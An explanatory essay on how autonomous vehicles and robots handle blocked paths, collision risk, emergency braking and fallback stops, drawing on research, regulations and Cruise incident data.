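Oddly, this lets the car cross the line into a clear oncoming lane when the van is 10 m ahead, because it would otherwise hit the van. At 40 m it may not cross, because it can avoid a collision by stopping. However, the Uniform Vehicle Code requires drivers to keep to their lane only "as nearly as practicable", so passing a stationary van may not break that provision. The constraint y ≤ 2.55 leaves this qualification out. The argument is weaker if the centre line is double yellow.

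### When any risk outranks all progress

The discussion so far has assumed that the planner can predict with certainty which paths lead to a collision, but in real traffic it can only estimate probabilities. Goodall points out that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer eight, and that nobody can accurately predict what nearby vehicles will do that far ahead. Driving at any significant speed therefore involves some risk.

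Suppose designers interpret "do not collide" as "minimise the probability of a collision" and rank it strictly above everything else. The oncoming lane looks clear, and the planner estimates a one-in-a-million chance of a collision if the car passes the van:

| | Pass the van | Wait behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a collision | 0.000001 | 0 |
| Distance over the centre line | 0.9 m | 0 m |
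| Delay | a few seconds | until the van moves |

The options differ in the first row, and under a lexicographic ranking that difference decides the choice, whatever the other rows contain, so the car waits. It would still wait if the risk were one in a billion and the delay a week. Removing the rule about the centre line would not change the result.

A one-in-a-million risk of a crash is small by the standards of ordinary driving. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, calculates from American figures for 2009 that a vehicle crashed about once every 160,000 miles. At that rate, a car runs a one-in-a-million risk about every 260 m. A rule that forbids a car to pass the van because of such a risk would therefore also forbid it to drive down the street.

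Goodall makes much the same point about Asimov's First Law. A car that followed it literally might not shift into gear, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. Replacing "injure" with "collide" does not solve this, since entering traffic also carries some risk of a collision.

The car's choice also depends on the zero in the table. If the planner put the chance of another driver hitting the waiting car from behind at two in a million, the car would pass the van under the same strict ranking. A planner is likely to underestimate the risk of waiting if it looks only a few seconds ahead or counts only collisions that the car itself would cause.

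Designers can instead set a threshold and treat every risk below it as zero. With a threshold of one in 100,000, passing and waiting count as equally safe under the collision rule, so the lower rules decide between them. But the designers then accept some risk of a collision for the sake of progress, which the strict ranking was meant to exclude.

A threshold also makes the outcome sensitive to errors in the estimates. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) tested a planner of this kind among pedestrians. When the planner overstated the uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements but understated the uncertainty about the robot's own position, it struggled to find any acceptable path. When it overstated both, it became aggressive, because the same total probability is lower at every point when spread over a larger area. If a pedestrian is equally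 likely to be anywhere within 4 m², the chance that they are in a particular square metre is 25%. Within 400 m², it is 0.25%. With a threshold of 1%, the robot would avoid that square metre in the first case and drive through it in the second, although the pedestrian's position is much less certain.

### The freezing robot

*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes a general form of this difficulty, the freezing robot problem. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. Trautman's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), states that a usable path exists in most such cases.

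Uncertain predictions are one likely cause, because uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead a planner predicts. Suppose passing the van takes 6 s, and an oncoming car is 100 m from the point where the passing car will return to its lane. At a steady 13 m/s, the oncoming car covers 78 m in those 6 s, which leaves 22 m to spare. But if it accelerated at 3 m/s² throughout, it would cover an extra ½ × 3 × 6² = 54 m, or 132 m in all. A planner that allows for this worst case will not pass, and on a busy street a large enough gap may never come.

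Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movements more accurately. Trautman argues that even perfect predictions would not be enough, because each additional person takes up more of a fixed area and the robot's best remaining route becomes steadily worse. Uncertainty about people's movements further increases the space the robot has to avoid. Even in a sparse crowd, a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go all the way around them.

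Such predictions don't account for how people react. Pedestrians who are about to meet usually both move aside a little, which Trautman calls joint collision avoidance. A planner that treats other people's paths as fixed cannot find the openings they would make for the robot. But assuming that everyone will give way would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

Trautman's planner instead predicts the paths of the robot and the people together. It starts with a separate prediction for each of them. For each combination of paths, it then multiplies the probability by a factor for every pair at every moment:

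1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the two, h controls how far apart they need to be, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly the factor penalizes closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when they are in the same place, 0.40 when they are h apart and 0.99 when they are 3h apart. This makes combinations with near collisions very unlikely, and in the most likely ones the robot and the people make room for each other. The robot takes the next step of its own path in the most likely combination, then recalculates with new observations. If someone is clearly not making room, those observations eventually outweigh the assumption of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

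Trautman first tested the planner on video of pedestrians at a university building in Zurich. Over ten runs, its paths averaged 370 pixels long, compared with 378 for the pedestrians who had walked the same routes and 403 for a planner that assumed no cooperation. The people in the video could not react to a simulated robot, so the test shows only that the planner anticipated openings they had made for someone else.

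The main experiment took place in a Caltech dining hall, where a wheeled robot had to cross 6 m of floor at up to 0.3 m/s. Trautman followed the robot, stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent, and counted those runs as unsafe. The 488 runs included 85 in which people steered the robot remotely. The planner that assumed no cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63%). The cooperative planner was unsafe in 25 of 89 (28%), and a version that also modelled where diners were heading was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19%). All three usually failed when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. Trautman both designed the planners and decided when to stop the robot, which may have affected the counts, but the difference is large.

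The planner that assumed no cooperation often tried to creep along the walls, but the robot could not steer precisely enough to do this safely. A simpler planner behaved more like the car behind the van. It could move only in a straight line, and it picked the highest speed at which the estimated probability of a collision was below 30%. If no speed qualified, it stopped. Even with this lenient threshold, it "almost never moved forward" in dense crowds and in effect waited for them to thin out.

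### From crowds to traffic

Researchers have since applied the idea to roads. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024), for example, applies it to cars passing other vehicles on narrow roads. Worst-case planning doesn't always end in a permitted stop. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Planning for Autonomous Forced Merging* (2024) notes that it can also make the planning problem infeasible when a car has to merge onto a highway. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) explains that even less cautious planners can fail this way, because the clearance they require grows with uncertainty and can exceed the space on the road.

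As *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out, worst-case planning still has the advantage that it needs no accurate forecast of what others will do, provided they stay within the assumed limits. In tests on fifty maps in *StochSIPP* (2026), risk-taking planners were faster but failed in about half the trials. Yet the cautious planners returned no plan when every route passed through a gate that might be closed. The paper's own method plans a safe response to each thing the robot might observe on the way. For the car behind the van, this could mean edging out to see past it, with a safe way back if a truck is coming.

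A machine can also try to get the cooperation it needs. The robot in *L2B* (2020) addresses pedestrians to clear a path. *Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) tested a small-scale car that probes whether other drivers will let it merge. In each trial, only one of two traffic cars would yield. A version that did not probe could merge only if it happened to be next to that car. The probing version merged faster and kept a similar minimum distance from the others.

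But relying on cooperation is riskier at road speeds. The dining hall robot could stop almost instantly, while a car at 13 m/s needs 21 m to stop at the braking rate used above. If an oncoming driver does not make room as predicted, the car may have too little time to respond.

### A duty to make progress

The natural remedy is to add a positive duty to make progress, but such a duty is hard to word. "Eventually get past the van" is too weak, because a car that has waited for an hour has not yet broken it. "Always keep moving", as a hard constraint, would make the planning problem infeasible whenever oncoming traffic blocked the way past. The duty therefore needs a limit on delay, such as 30 seconds, or a penalty that grows as the car waits.

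The duty also needs a condition for when it applies. The van may be double-parked, or it may be the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, in which case the car should stay behind it. The duty also should not require ideal conditions before the car moves. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* discusses a rule that a car changing lanes should not wait for the perfect gap, since this would stall traffic.

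The duty's place in the ranking matters as much as its wording. If it ranks below the rule about the centre line, the car still waits, because that rule settles the choice before progress is considered. If it ranks above the collision rule, the car will pull out after 30 seconds even if a truck is coming. If it ranks just above a rule about leaving cyclists enough room, the car would squeeze past a cyclist to save time. For the van, the duty should rank below the collision rule and above the rule about the centre line.

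Progress cannot rank above some traffic laws and below others if the whole traffic code is a single rule, as in Gerdes and Thornton's doubtful fourth rule. Progress may need to outrank the rule against crossing the centre line, but it should not outrank the rule against running a red light, or the car would drive through a long red light as soon as the junction was clear. Designers would have to divide the traffic code and rank its parts separately.

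A duty to make progress, even when ranked correctly, has no effect if the collision rule above it compares exact probabilities. The car will wait at zero risk rather than pass at a risk of one in a million, however long it has been stopped. The duty can get the car moving only if the designers have also decided how much collision risk is small enough to ignore.

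## The argument for stopping as the default

So far, stopping has looked like a defect, something a car does because its rules leave it nothing better. There is also a serious case for it. A stationary vehicle can do little damage by its own motion, and stopping requires little more than working brakes. But people who recommend stopping may mean any of three things:

- Emergency braking: the car brakes as hard as it can because a collision is likely. A pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead.
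- A fallback stop: the car brings itself to rest because its trip cannot or should not go on. A sensor fails on a clear road.
- Staying put: a car that has already stopped does not move off. It waits behind the van, or in the lane where its fallback left it.

Emergency braking and staying stopped need separate arguments. Braking lasts a second or two and protects whoever is in front of the car. The car may then stay stopped for an hour, and the danger during that time is unrelated to its own speed.

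### Braking in a straight line

The philosopher Davnall (2019) gives the fullest argument for emergency braking in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. Philosophers have described many cases in which a car must choose whom to hit. In one of Patrick Lin's, the car can swerve into an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother, and it will kill both if it doesn't swerve. Davnall reduces these cases to one, in which a well-maintained car is about to hit something and will hit something else if it swerves. Neither object is a vehicle. Davnall argues that the car should brake as hard as it can in a straight line, whatever the two objects are.

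The reason, as Davnall explains, is that braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. A rolling tyre grips the road better than a sliding one, up to a maximum called the limiting friction. A car that swerves has to brake less hard, so any collision happens at a higher speed. If braking and steering together exceed the limiting friction, the car skids and may spin, taking the impact on its side. Davnall quotes figures that put a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph at 3% in a frontal collision and 25% in a side impact.

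Davnall adds the braking and steering forces together, which overstates how much braking a car loses when it swerves. The forces act at right angles, so they combine like the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. Suppose the tyres allow 8 m/s² in total and a pedestrian is 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 13 m/s. If the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 6.4 m/s. If it uses 4 m/s² for steering, √(8² − 4²) = 6.9 m/s² remains for braking. After 8 m it has moved about a metre sideways and is travelling at about 7.5 m/s, with over a third more energy than if it had braked in a straight line. That difference matters, but it hardly makes every swerve "wildly risky", as Davnall puts it. The rest of the case for braking in a straight line has to come from the danger of losing control and the limits of the car's information.

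Davnall is more persuasive here. Swerving makes sense only if the car can tell that it would lead to a much less serious collision. Its sensors detect a crowd from the side, so they may miss people standing behind others, and they cannot reliably judge age or frailty. Children who run into the road may jump back towards the pavement, into the path of the swerve. Even with nobody else about, the car would need to know that the verge hides no ditch or bump that could make it roll or skid. To learn more about the people around it, the car would need constant access to personal data on everyone in the street, because there is no time to look anything up once a collision is seconds away. Braking, by contrast, is already the expected response, both under road law and among other people.

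One assumption is that both options end in a collision. If a builder's skip stood where the van was, 10 m ahead, and the oncoming lane were empty, the car would hit the skip at 3 m/s if it braked and nothing if it steered. Davnall favours braking even in cases like this, arguing that the car can rarely be sure a swerve is safe, and notes that sensors need a longer range to check an oncoming lane. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that braking is always better, since a car may already have observed for several seconds that the lane is empty.

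The other large assumption, which Davnall states openly, is that no second vehicle is involved. Davnall argues that if there is traffic behind, rear-end collisions are usually mild because both vehicles are travelling at about the same speed when the braking begins. But the damage depends on the difference in speed at impact. Suppose both cars are travelling at 13 m/s, 10 m apart, and the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react. If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it has almost stopped before the driver behind starts to brake, and the cars collide with a speed difference of about 12 m/s.

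Davnall also points out that the driver behind would be at fault for following too closely. Fault determines who pays for the injuries but doesn't prevent them. In one of Davnall's examples, a loose tarpaulin blows in front of a car with a large truck close behind, and the car would do better to brake less hard. Davnall hesitates to let cars make that judgement, because they would have to decide which objects are worth hitting. For traffic with several vehicles, Davnall concludes only that an emergency stop policy is good enough to be worth considering.

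### What people think the car should do

Public opinion also favors straight-line braking, at least in a simple case. *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with a total of 1,638 people. The Society for Risk Analysis describes the experiments in a press release, *To crash or swerve?* (2018).

In the first experiment, 872 people read about a car with a pedestrian suddenly in its path. The car could make an emergency stop either in its lane or after swerving right, which would endanger a bystander on the pavement. The chance of hitting the pedestrian was 20%, 50% or 80%. The chance of hitting the bystander was 50% in one condition and unknown in another.

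More than 85% of participants chose to stay in the lane, and about 70% did when the risk to the bystander was unknown. Nobody chose to swerve when the pedestrian's risk was 20% and the bystander's was 50%. When both risks were 50%, people rated staying as more acceptable than swerving. Choices varied considerably with the probabilities when participants knew them, so the 85% figure does not apply to every combination. But Meder and colleagues conclude that people regard staying as a reasonable default even when it does not minimise the expected loss, as when the pedestrian's risk is 80% and the bystander's is 50%.

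In the second experiment, 766 people judged the car knowing the outcome. If the car had stayed in its lane, they judged it the same whether or not it hit someone. If it had swerved, about 40% thought swerving was right when it hit no one, but fewer than 20% did when it hit someone. A manufacturer could reasonably expect less blame if a stop goes wrong than if a swerve does.

This is evidence of what people accept, not of which manoeuvre injures fewer people. It is also weak evidence about stopping itself, because the car made an emergency stop in both options and participants chose only where it would brake. The preference weakens as the number of lives at risk grows. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, which weighed pedestrians against a car's occupants, people found swerving significantly more acceptable with four lives at risk against one than with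 one against one. For self-driving cars, the increase already appeared at two against one.

### Braking in Mobileye's safety rules

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives braking a more precise role. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, build it on five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as something others give, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another. For the first rule, they calculate the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

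d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car may brake at up to B. With ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², a car following another needs a gap of 20.7 m when both travel at 13 m/s. Behind a stationary van, v_f is zero and the gap becomes 31.3 m.

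When the gap is too short, the rear car has to brake at b or harder after its response time. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* explains that the braking lasts until the car has restored the safe distance or come to a complete stop, whichever happens first. In moving traffic the car will often restore the distance first, so a stop is a possible result of the manoeuvre but not its aim. If the car does stop, it must not start again while the gap is still unsafe. But with the values above, a stationary car needs only 0.4 m behind a stationary van, so the gap rule allows a car that has stopped 3 m back to move off, and it is the rule about the centre line that keeps it there.

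Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain why braking fits well into their system. Each nearby vehicle in front sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car follows the lowest limit. If the limit is −4 m/s² for the van and 1 m/s² for a cyclist, then −4 m/s² satisfies both. Upper limits can never contradict one another, so the planning problem cannot become infeasible in the way that it can with hard constraints on position.

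But this works only because the car has no duty to the driver behind. If another rule required it to accelerate by at least 0.5 m/s² when someone approached fast from the rear, the car could not obey both rules, since no acceleration is both below −4 m/s² and at least 0.5 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss such a rule but leave it out because the car would have to consider all the surrounding vehicles together, which takes much more computation and a different proof. Their model protects the front car by requiring the follower to keep a safe distance. The guarantee no longer holds if the follower is too close or the front car brakes harder than B.

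The fifth rule also sets Responsibility-Sensitive Safety apart from Davnall's policy. With the van 10 m ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision, but steering can if the oncoming lane is clear. In that case, the rule as worded requires the car to steer.

### The case for a fallback stop

A fallback stop is harder to justify than emergency braking, because there may be nobody in front to protect. The argument for it, and for staying put afterwards, has three premises:

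1. A vehicle that moves less creates less risk.
2. Other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle.
3. The stop is temporary, and someone can end it safely.

If all three are true, a vehicle that cannot or should not continue ought to stop and wait until someone has dealt with the problem.

The assumptions behind stopping as the default are sometimes true. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) describes a driverless vehicle that shields roadworks on German motorways. It travels on the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h, and braking at 4 m/s² stops it from that speed within 1.4 m. When it exceeds its system limits, it switches to a mode called Safe Halt. The engineers gave failures to detect an obstacle in its path the mildest rating in their analysis, because the people involved can generally control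 the situation at that speed. They took the danger of it straying from the shoulder into the motorway more seriously. They had originally wanted it to use the right-hand lane to get around obstacles, but dropped the plan as too challenging for the project.

A robotaxi in city traffic has none of these advantages.

### Less motion and the car behind

The first premise is true of a vehicle alone on the road. In traffic, the danger also depends on differences in speed. A car travelling at 13 m/s among others at the same speed is almost motionless relative to them, and stopping creates a difference in speed.

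In *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) simulated sudden braking by cars that a person drives over a radio link, with no onboard automation that could take over. If the link fails, the car cannot carry on because nobody is driving it, so a common design brakes at once to a standstill. The driver behind gets no warning, because a lost connection is not visible in the way a red light or a child in the road is.

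Brettin and colleagues took recordings that a drone had made above a straight city street, picked out pairs of vehicles in which one was following the other, and used about 186,000 recorded moments as starting points. In each, the front vehicle began to brake. They used two models of the driver behind. One brakes steadily at 3.41 m/s² after a delay, and the other adjusts its braking to the gap and often brakes more gently. The table gives the share of starting points that ended in a collision, with the range covering both models:

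| Reaction time of the driver behind | Front vehicle brakes at 3.41 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.71 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

Brettin and colleagues cite one source that uses 2 s for the great majority of drivers, and an American highway standard that uses 2.5 s. The percentages do not predict how often real stops would cause crashes, because they count only moments when someone was already following, all on one road, and a single tailgater contributes many nearly identical moments. The simulation does establish that such collisions are plausible, as Brettin and colleagues claim.

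A supporter of fallback stops can reply that the table favours gentle braking over hard braking but does not count against stopping. This is a good reply if the vehicle can still detect its surroundings and steer. From 13 m/s, braking at 1.71 m/s² takes 49 m, compared with 25 m under harder braking. A vehicle with working sensors can check that those 49 m are clear and monitor the car behind while slowing. A vehicle that has lost its sensors or its steering might leave its lane or hit something ahead in the extra distance. The first premise is therefore weakest when little on the vehicle works except the brakes, which is also when a simple stop seems most attractive.

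### Whether other drivers can adapt

Once the vehicle has stopped, the danger depends largely on whether others notice it in time and have room to avoid it. A driver who takes 2 s to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 47 m to stop from 13 m/s. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), the same driver needs 173 m. The second premise is therefore much more plausible on a city street, where people are used to double-parked vans, than on a motorway.

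Drivers who go around a stopped car may also have to enter the oncoming lane, so they take on some of the risk that the car avoids by staying put. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), a study of experts' views, gives waiting behind another vehicle as an example of a choice whose risk may be small at first but grow as the surrounding traffic changes. Brettin and colleagues also cite incident reports in which fallback stops obstructed traffic.

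The best argument for stopping is that a stationary car is easier to predict than a moving one with a fault. A stopped car will not swerve, and its warning lights help other drivers anticipate it. This is a good reason to stop rather than keep driving with a serious defect, but not to stop in the road rather than pull aside first, since a car that has pulled aside is just as predictable and less in the way.

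### In the lane, on the shoulder or off the road

Stopping in the lane requires the least of a damaged vehicle. Braking at 4 m/s², a car traveling at 30 m/s stops in 7.5 s and 113 m, and on a straight road it hardly has to steer. To reach the shoulder, it has to locate the shoulder, find a gap in any lane in between, and steer reliably. To leave the road, it may have to drive on to the next exit or parking area.

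*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the risks of stopping in different places, and stresses that its ordering of them is illustrative, not measured. Stopping in a motorway lane is not usually considered safe, so the vehicle should have a strong incentive to leave the lane. The hard shoulder usually involves the least risk. In a town, stopping in the lane is less critical because traffic is slower, but the vehicle should still move aside if it can.

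Driving on with a defect is also risky, so a designer has to compare that risk with the risk of stopping. Suppose a car with a damaged sensor is on a motorway where traffic moves at 30 m/s, and the next exit is 2 km away. At 10 m/s, the car reaches the exit in 200 s, and traffic behind it approaches at a relative speed of 20 m/s. If it stops in the lane and help takes 20 minutes, traffic approaches at a relative speed of 30 m/s for six times as long. On these figures, driving slowly to the exit seems clearly better. The answer changes if the defect could make the car veer into the next lane, or if there is an empty shoulder beside it.

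A default of simply stopping omits this comparison. A better default would have the vehicle reach the best stopping place that its remaining abilities allow, taking into account the risk of getting there.

### Lowest risk or acceptable risk

A minimal risk condition can be unsafe, despite its name, because the lowest available risk may still be too high. If stopping in the lane carries a one-in-twenty chance of a serious crash and every other option carries a one-in-ten chance, stopping minimises the risk, but nobody would call it safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* likewise explains that a vehicle is in a safe state only if it poses no unreasonable risk, and that the risk in a minimal risk condition may exceed that threshold.

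Current rules use both standards, sometimes in one sentence:

- SAE's 2021 definition asks only for a reduced risk of a crash. It sets no level that the remaining risk must stay below.
- The EU's 2022 definition treats a "safe condition" and the minimal risk condition as the same thing, so it assumes that the lowest risk is a safe one.
- The German Road Traffic Act requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a state that minimises risk when it reaches a system limit, develops a fault that impairs its driving, or comes to the edge of its defined operating range.
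- The German Ethics Commission's 2017 guidelines say that a vehicle must enter a "safe condition" by itself in an emergency, and call for a common definition of that term. (The commission's report paved the way for the country's 2021 law on autonomous driving, according to *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023).)

The United Nations rules on automated driving apply the stricter standard to the driving system as a whole. The UN body responsible for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers have to demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), monitor and report its performance on the road. The drafters seem to have become more careful about the word "minimal". A May 2026 proposal listed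 by GlobalAutoRegs would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". "Mitigated" is the weaker term because it means only that the risk has been reduced, not that it is as small as possible.

Most definitions of the fallback require a lower or the lowest risk, while the UN test for the whole system requires an acceptable one. A vehicle could meet the first requirement at every stop and still fail the second. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that connects the two by considering how often a vehicle stops, how dangerous its stopping places are, and how quickly someone resolves each stop. With invented numbers, a fleet that makes 10 stops per million kilometres, each lasting 20 minutes with a 0.0001 chance per minute of being struck, would have 10 × 20 × 0.0001 = 0.02 collisions per million kilometres while stopped. Cutting the average stop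 to 2 minutes would reduce this tenfold without changing the manoeuvre. Whether a fallback stop is acceptable therefore depends partly on the third premise, that someone can end it.

### Ending the stop

Whether a stop is temporary depends on its cause. Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 possible reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre into three groups. The largest covers trouble within the operational design domain: accidents, hardware and software faults, a lost radio connection, flash ice, fog banks, objects on the road, roadworks, and violent interference by passengers. Another covers reaching the edge of the domain, for instance because signs or markings are wrong. The last covers whatever the designers underestimated or did not anticipate.

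Some of these causes, such as fog and rain, go away by themselves. But a broken sensor stays broken, and a car that stops because it has entered a radio dead spot stays in it until it moves.

The usual solution is for a remote operator to find out what has happened inside and outside the vehicle, check that the cause is gone, and then decide whether to leave the vehicle where it is, return it to traffic, or have it limp somewhere better. Each option can go wrong. Moving a vehicle from a motorway lane to the shoulder seems urgent, but the connection may drop halfway or the fault may send it into the next lane. Other drivers may also have got used to the stationary car and be confused when it moves. The second and third premises conflict here, because the better drivers have adapted to the stop, the more the restart will surprise them. On a hard shoulder, even a vehicle in perfect order may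 be safer staying there than accelerating from rest into fast traffic.

The operator makes these decisions under poor conditions. Most of the operator's information comes from the stopped vehicle, including from sensors that may have caused the stop. The operator may be watching several vehicles, and may have had nothing to do for hours before one suddenly needs attention. Kröger and Brettin conclude that errors are likely but may become rarer with experience.

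They took five of the causes and drew a tree of yes-or-no questions for each to see where such decisions lead, working in two brainstorming sessions with up to eight knowledgeable participants. In most cases the vehicle reached its stop safely. In some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits. Many branches ended with the vehicle temporarily back on the road, sometimes with part of its driving system still defective. The exercise shows which situations are conceivable but not how common they are. It also concerned private cars, and a fleet has further problems, such as a shoulder too small for several stopped vehicles.

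The law gives the operator little guidance. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The manufacturer's manual is supposed to give the procedure. Under German rules, the operator checks and approves manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. Swiss rules allow only a driver on the spot to move a vehicle that cannot move off by itself. An international standard from 2024, ISO 23793-1, requires human involvement whenever a vehicle resumes driving. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed instructions for the return to traffic in any of the rules they examined, and none at all for a vehicle whose fault persists.

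The EU's condition could keep a vehicle stopped in a dangerous place. Suppose a failed sensor has stopped a car in a motorway lane, but the car could still creep 4 m sideways to the shoulder. Read literally, the condition forbids the car from moving because the sensor is still broken. The centre-line rule created the same problem for the van, since staying put was the only permitted action even though a better one was available. An exception for moving to a safer stopping place would solve this.

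Kröger and Brettin's summary of the regulations also includes a "stuck" driving system as a trigger, which SAE's 2021 definitions do not. The car behind the van might qualify. It has already stopped, so a manoeuvre that ends in a stop would not help it, but the subsequent call to an operator could get it moving.

### When the operator is the reason for the risk

Remote help can take an autonomous car into a place where it may be unable to stop safely on its own. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* gives the example of a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain and calls an operator, who starts to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer stop the car safely, and the driving system would have to perform the fallback in conditions it was not designed for. It might brake hard in front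 of another vehicle or run into the workers.

SAE's 2021 text does not settle what should happen next. Its triggers for fallback are a failure and an exit from the operational design domain, but this car left its domain before the connection failed. For a connection lost during remote driving, SAE refers instead to a "failure mitigation strategy", such as stopping in the lane, which it distinguishes from achieving a minimal risk condition. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard on remote operation, warns that a vehicle which simply brakes to a halt without steering will often not be keeping the risk low.

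*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes that a remote operator should guide a vehicle only where a separate, purpose-built system can still bring it to an adequate stop without the connection. The condition is sensible, but it limits what operators can do. They are most useful in places the driving system cannot handle, and the separate system would have to work in those same places, although it would only need to stop the vehicle, not complete the trip.

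Kröger and Brettin suggest a similar limit for ordinary driving. If a vehicle can drive on a road but cannot stop there at acceptable risk, its designers should probably exclude that road from its operational design domain. A long bridge without a shoulder might fail this test even if the vehicle could normally cross it without trouble.

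## The hazards a stopped autonomous vehicle creates

The case for a fallback stop depends on three premises: a vehicle that moves less creates less risk, other road users can adapt to it, and someone can end the stop safely. Robotaxis have now carried passengers in American cities long enough to provide evidence on all three, but the evidence is uneven because collisions produce official reports and most other harm does not. The public usually learns of a blocked ambulance or a passenger stuck in a car only if someone films the incident or complains.

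The type of stop is often unclear too. A robotaxi may stand in a lane because of a red light, a pickup, a planner with no permitted way forward, or a fault that has triggered a fallback. These stops look the same from the pavement. Crash data that describe an autonomous vehicle as "stopped" when another car hit it don't distinguish them either, and a rear-end crash at a red light is not evidence against fallback stops.

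### Eleven incidents

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven publicly documented incidents, drawn from news reports, a 2024 California State Assembly hearing and San Francisco city agency documents, and labels each with the part of the driving system that seems to have failed. It lists control seven times, planning six and perception five, because it gives most incidents two labels. It concludes that stopping lowers the immediate risk of a collision but can obstruct traffic and emergency crews, and that vehicles need to understand gestures and spoken instructions from people at the scene.

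The examples make that conclusion plausible, but the totals mean little. Tandon and colleagues do not explain how they searched for incidents or what they left out, and five of the eleven incidents come from the same hearing. All eleven happened in California or Texas, and one involves a delivery robot rather than a car. Four are mainly about vehicles that moved when they should have stayed put or kept away, such as one that drove off from police officers during a traffic stop. The table also dates some incidents by their source's date, so an accident from October 2023 appears under 2024.

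San Francisco also had an interest. One of the documents is the city's application to overturn a decision that let the robotaxi company Cruise expand its service. The city's examples may still be accurate, but officials had a reason to collect ones unfavorable to the company.

Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that no central reporting system exists. They still describe the table as an attempt at a representative sample, which is too generous because a robotaxi that blocks a main road for an hour is far more likely to be reported in a newspaper or raised at a hearing than one that pauses for 30 seconds in a side street.

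### Struck from behind

The most useful official figures concern Cruise, which General Motors owned. In December 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into reports that Cruise's cars braked too hard or became immobilised. Its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2022), lists three crashes and two injuries among an estimated 242 vehicles. The news report *Cruise closes one robotaxi investigation with a recall* describes three cases in which another vehicle struck a Cruise car from behind.

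NHTSA closed the investigation in August 2024. By then it had data on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard, and it had determined that the cars contributed to ten crashes (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2024). Four of the ten crashes injured a vulnerable road user, a term that includes pedestrians and cyclists.

NHTSA's figures work out to about one crash for every 760 hard-braking events. Brettin and colleagues' simulations of sudden braking produced much higher rates, but they included only moments when another vehicle was following. NHTSA selected its events by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, whether or not braking was appropriate. Many of those events may have happened with no vehicle close behind, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other.

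In its August 2024 recall, Cruise gave three general causes for the hard braking: wrong predictions about road users following closely, less precise sensing because those road users were so near, and mistaken reactions to something ahead. All three are errors of perception or prediction, not conflicts between rules. Braking because of a misjudged vehicle close behind makes a rear-end crash more likely.

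None of the immobilisations that NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury once the car had stopped. The agency found that the risk depends heavily on where the car is and whether its hazard lights make it easy to see. These findings support the premise that other drivers can adapt to a stopped car, at least on the streets where Cruise operated.

How strongly it does so depends on the number of immobilisations, which the summary leaves out. As a rule of thumb, if n events have produced no crash, the chance of a crash per event could still be as high as about 3/n. That would be 1% for 300 immobilisations and 0.1% for 3,000.

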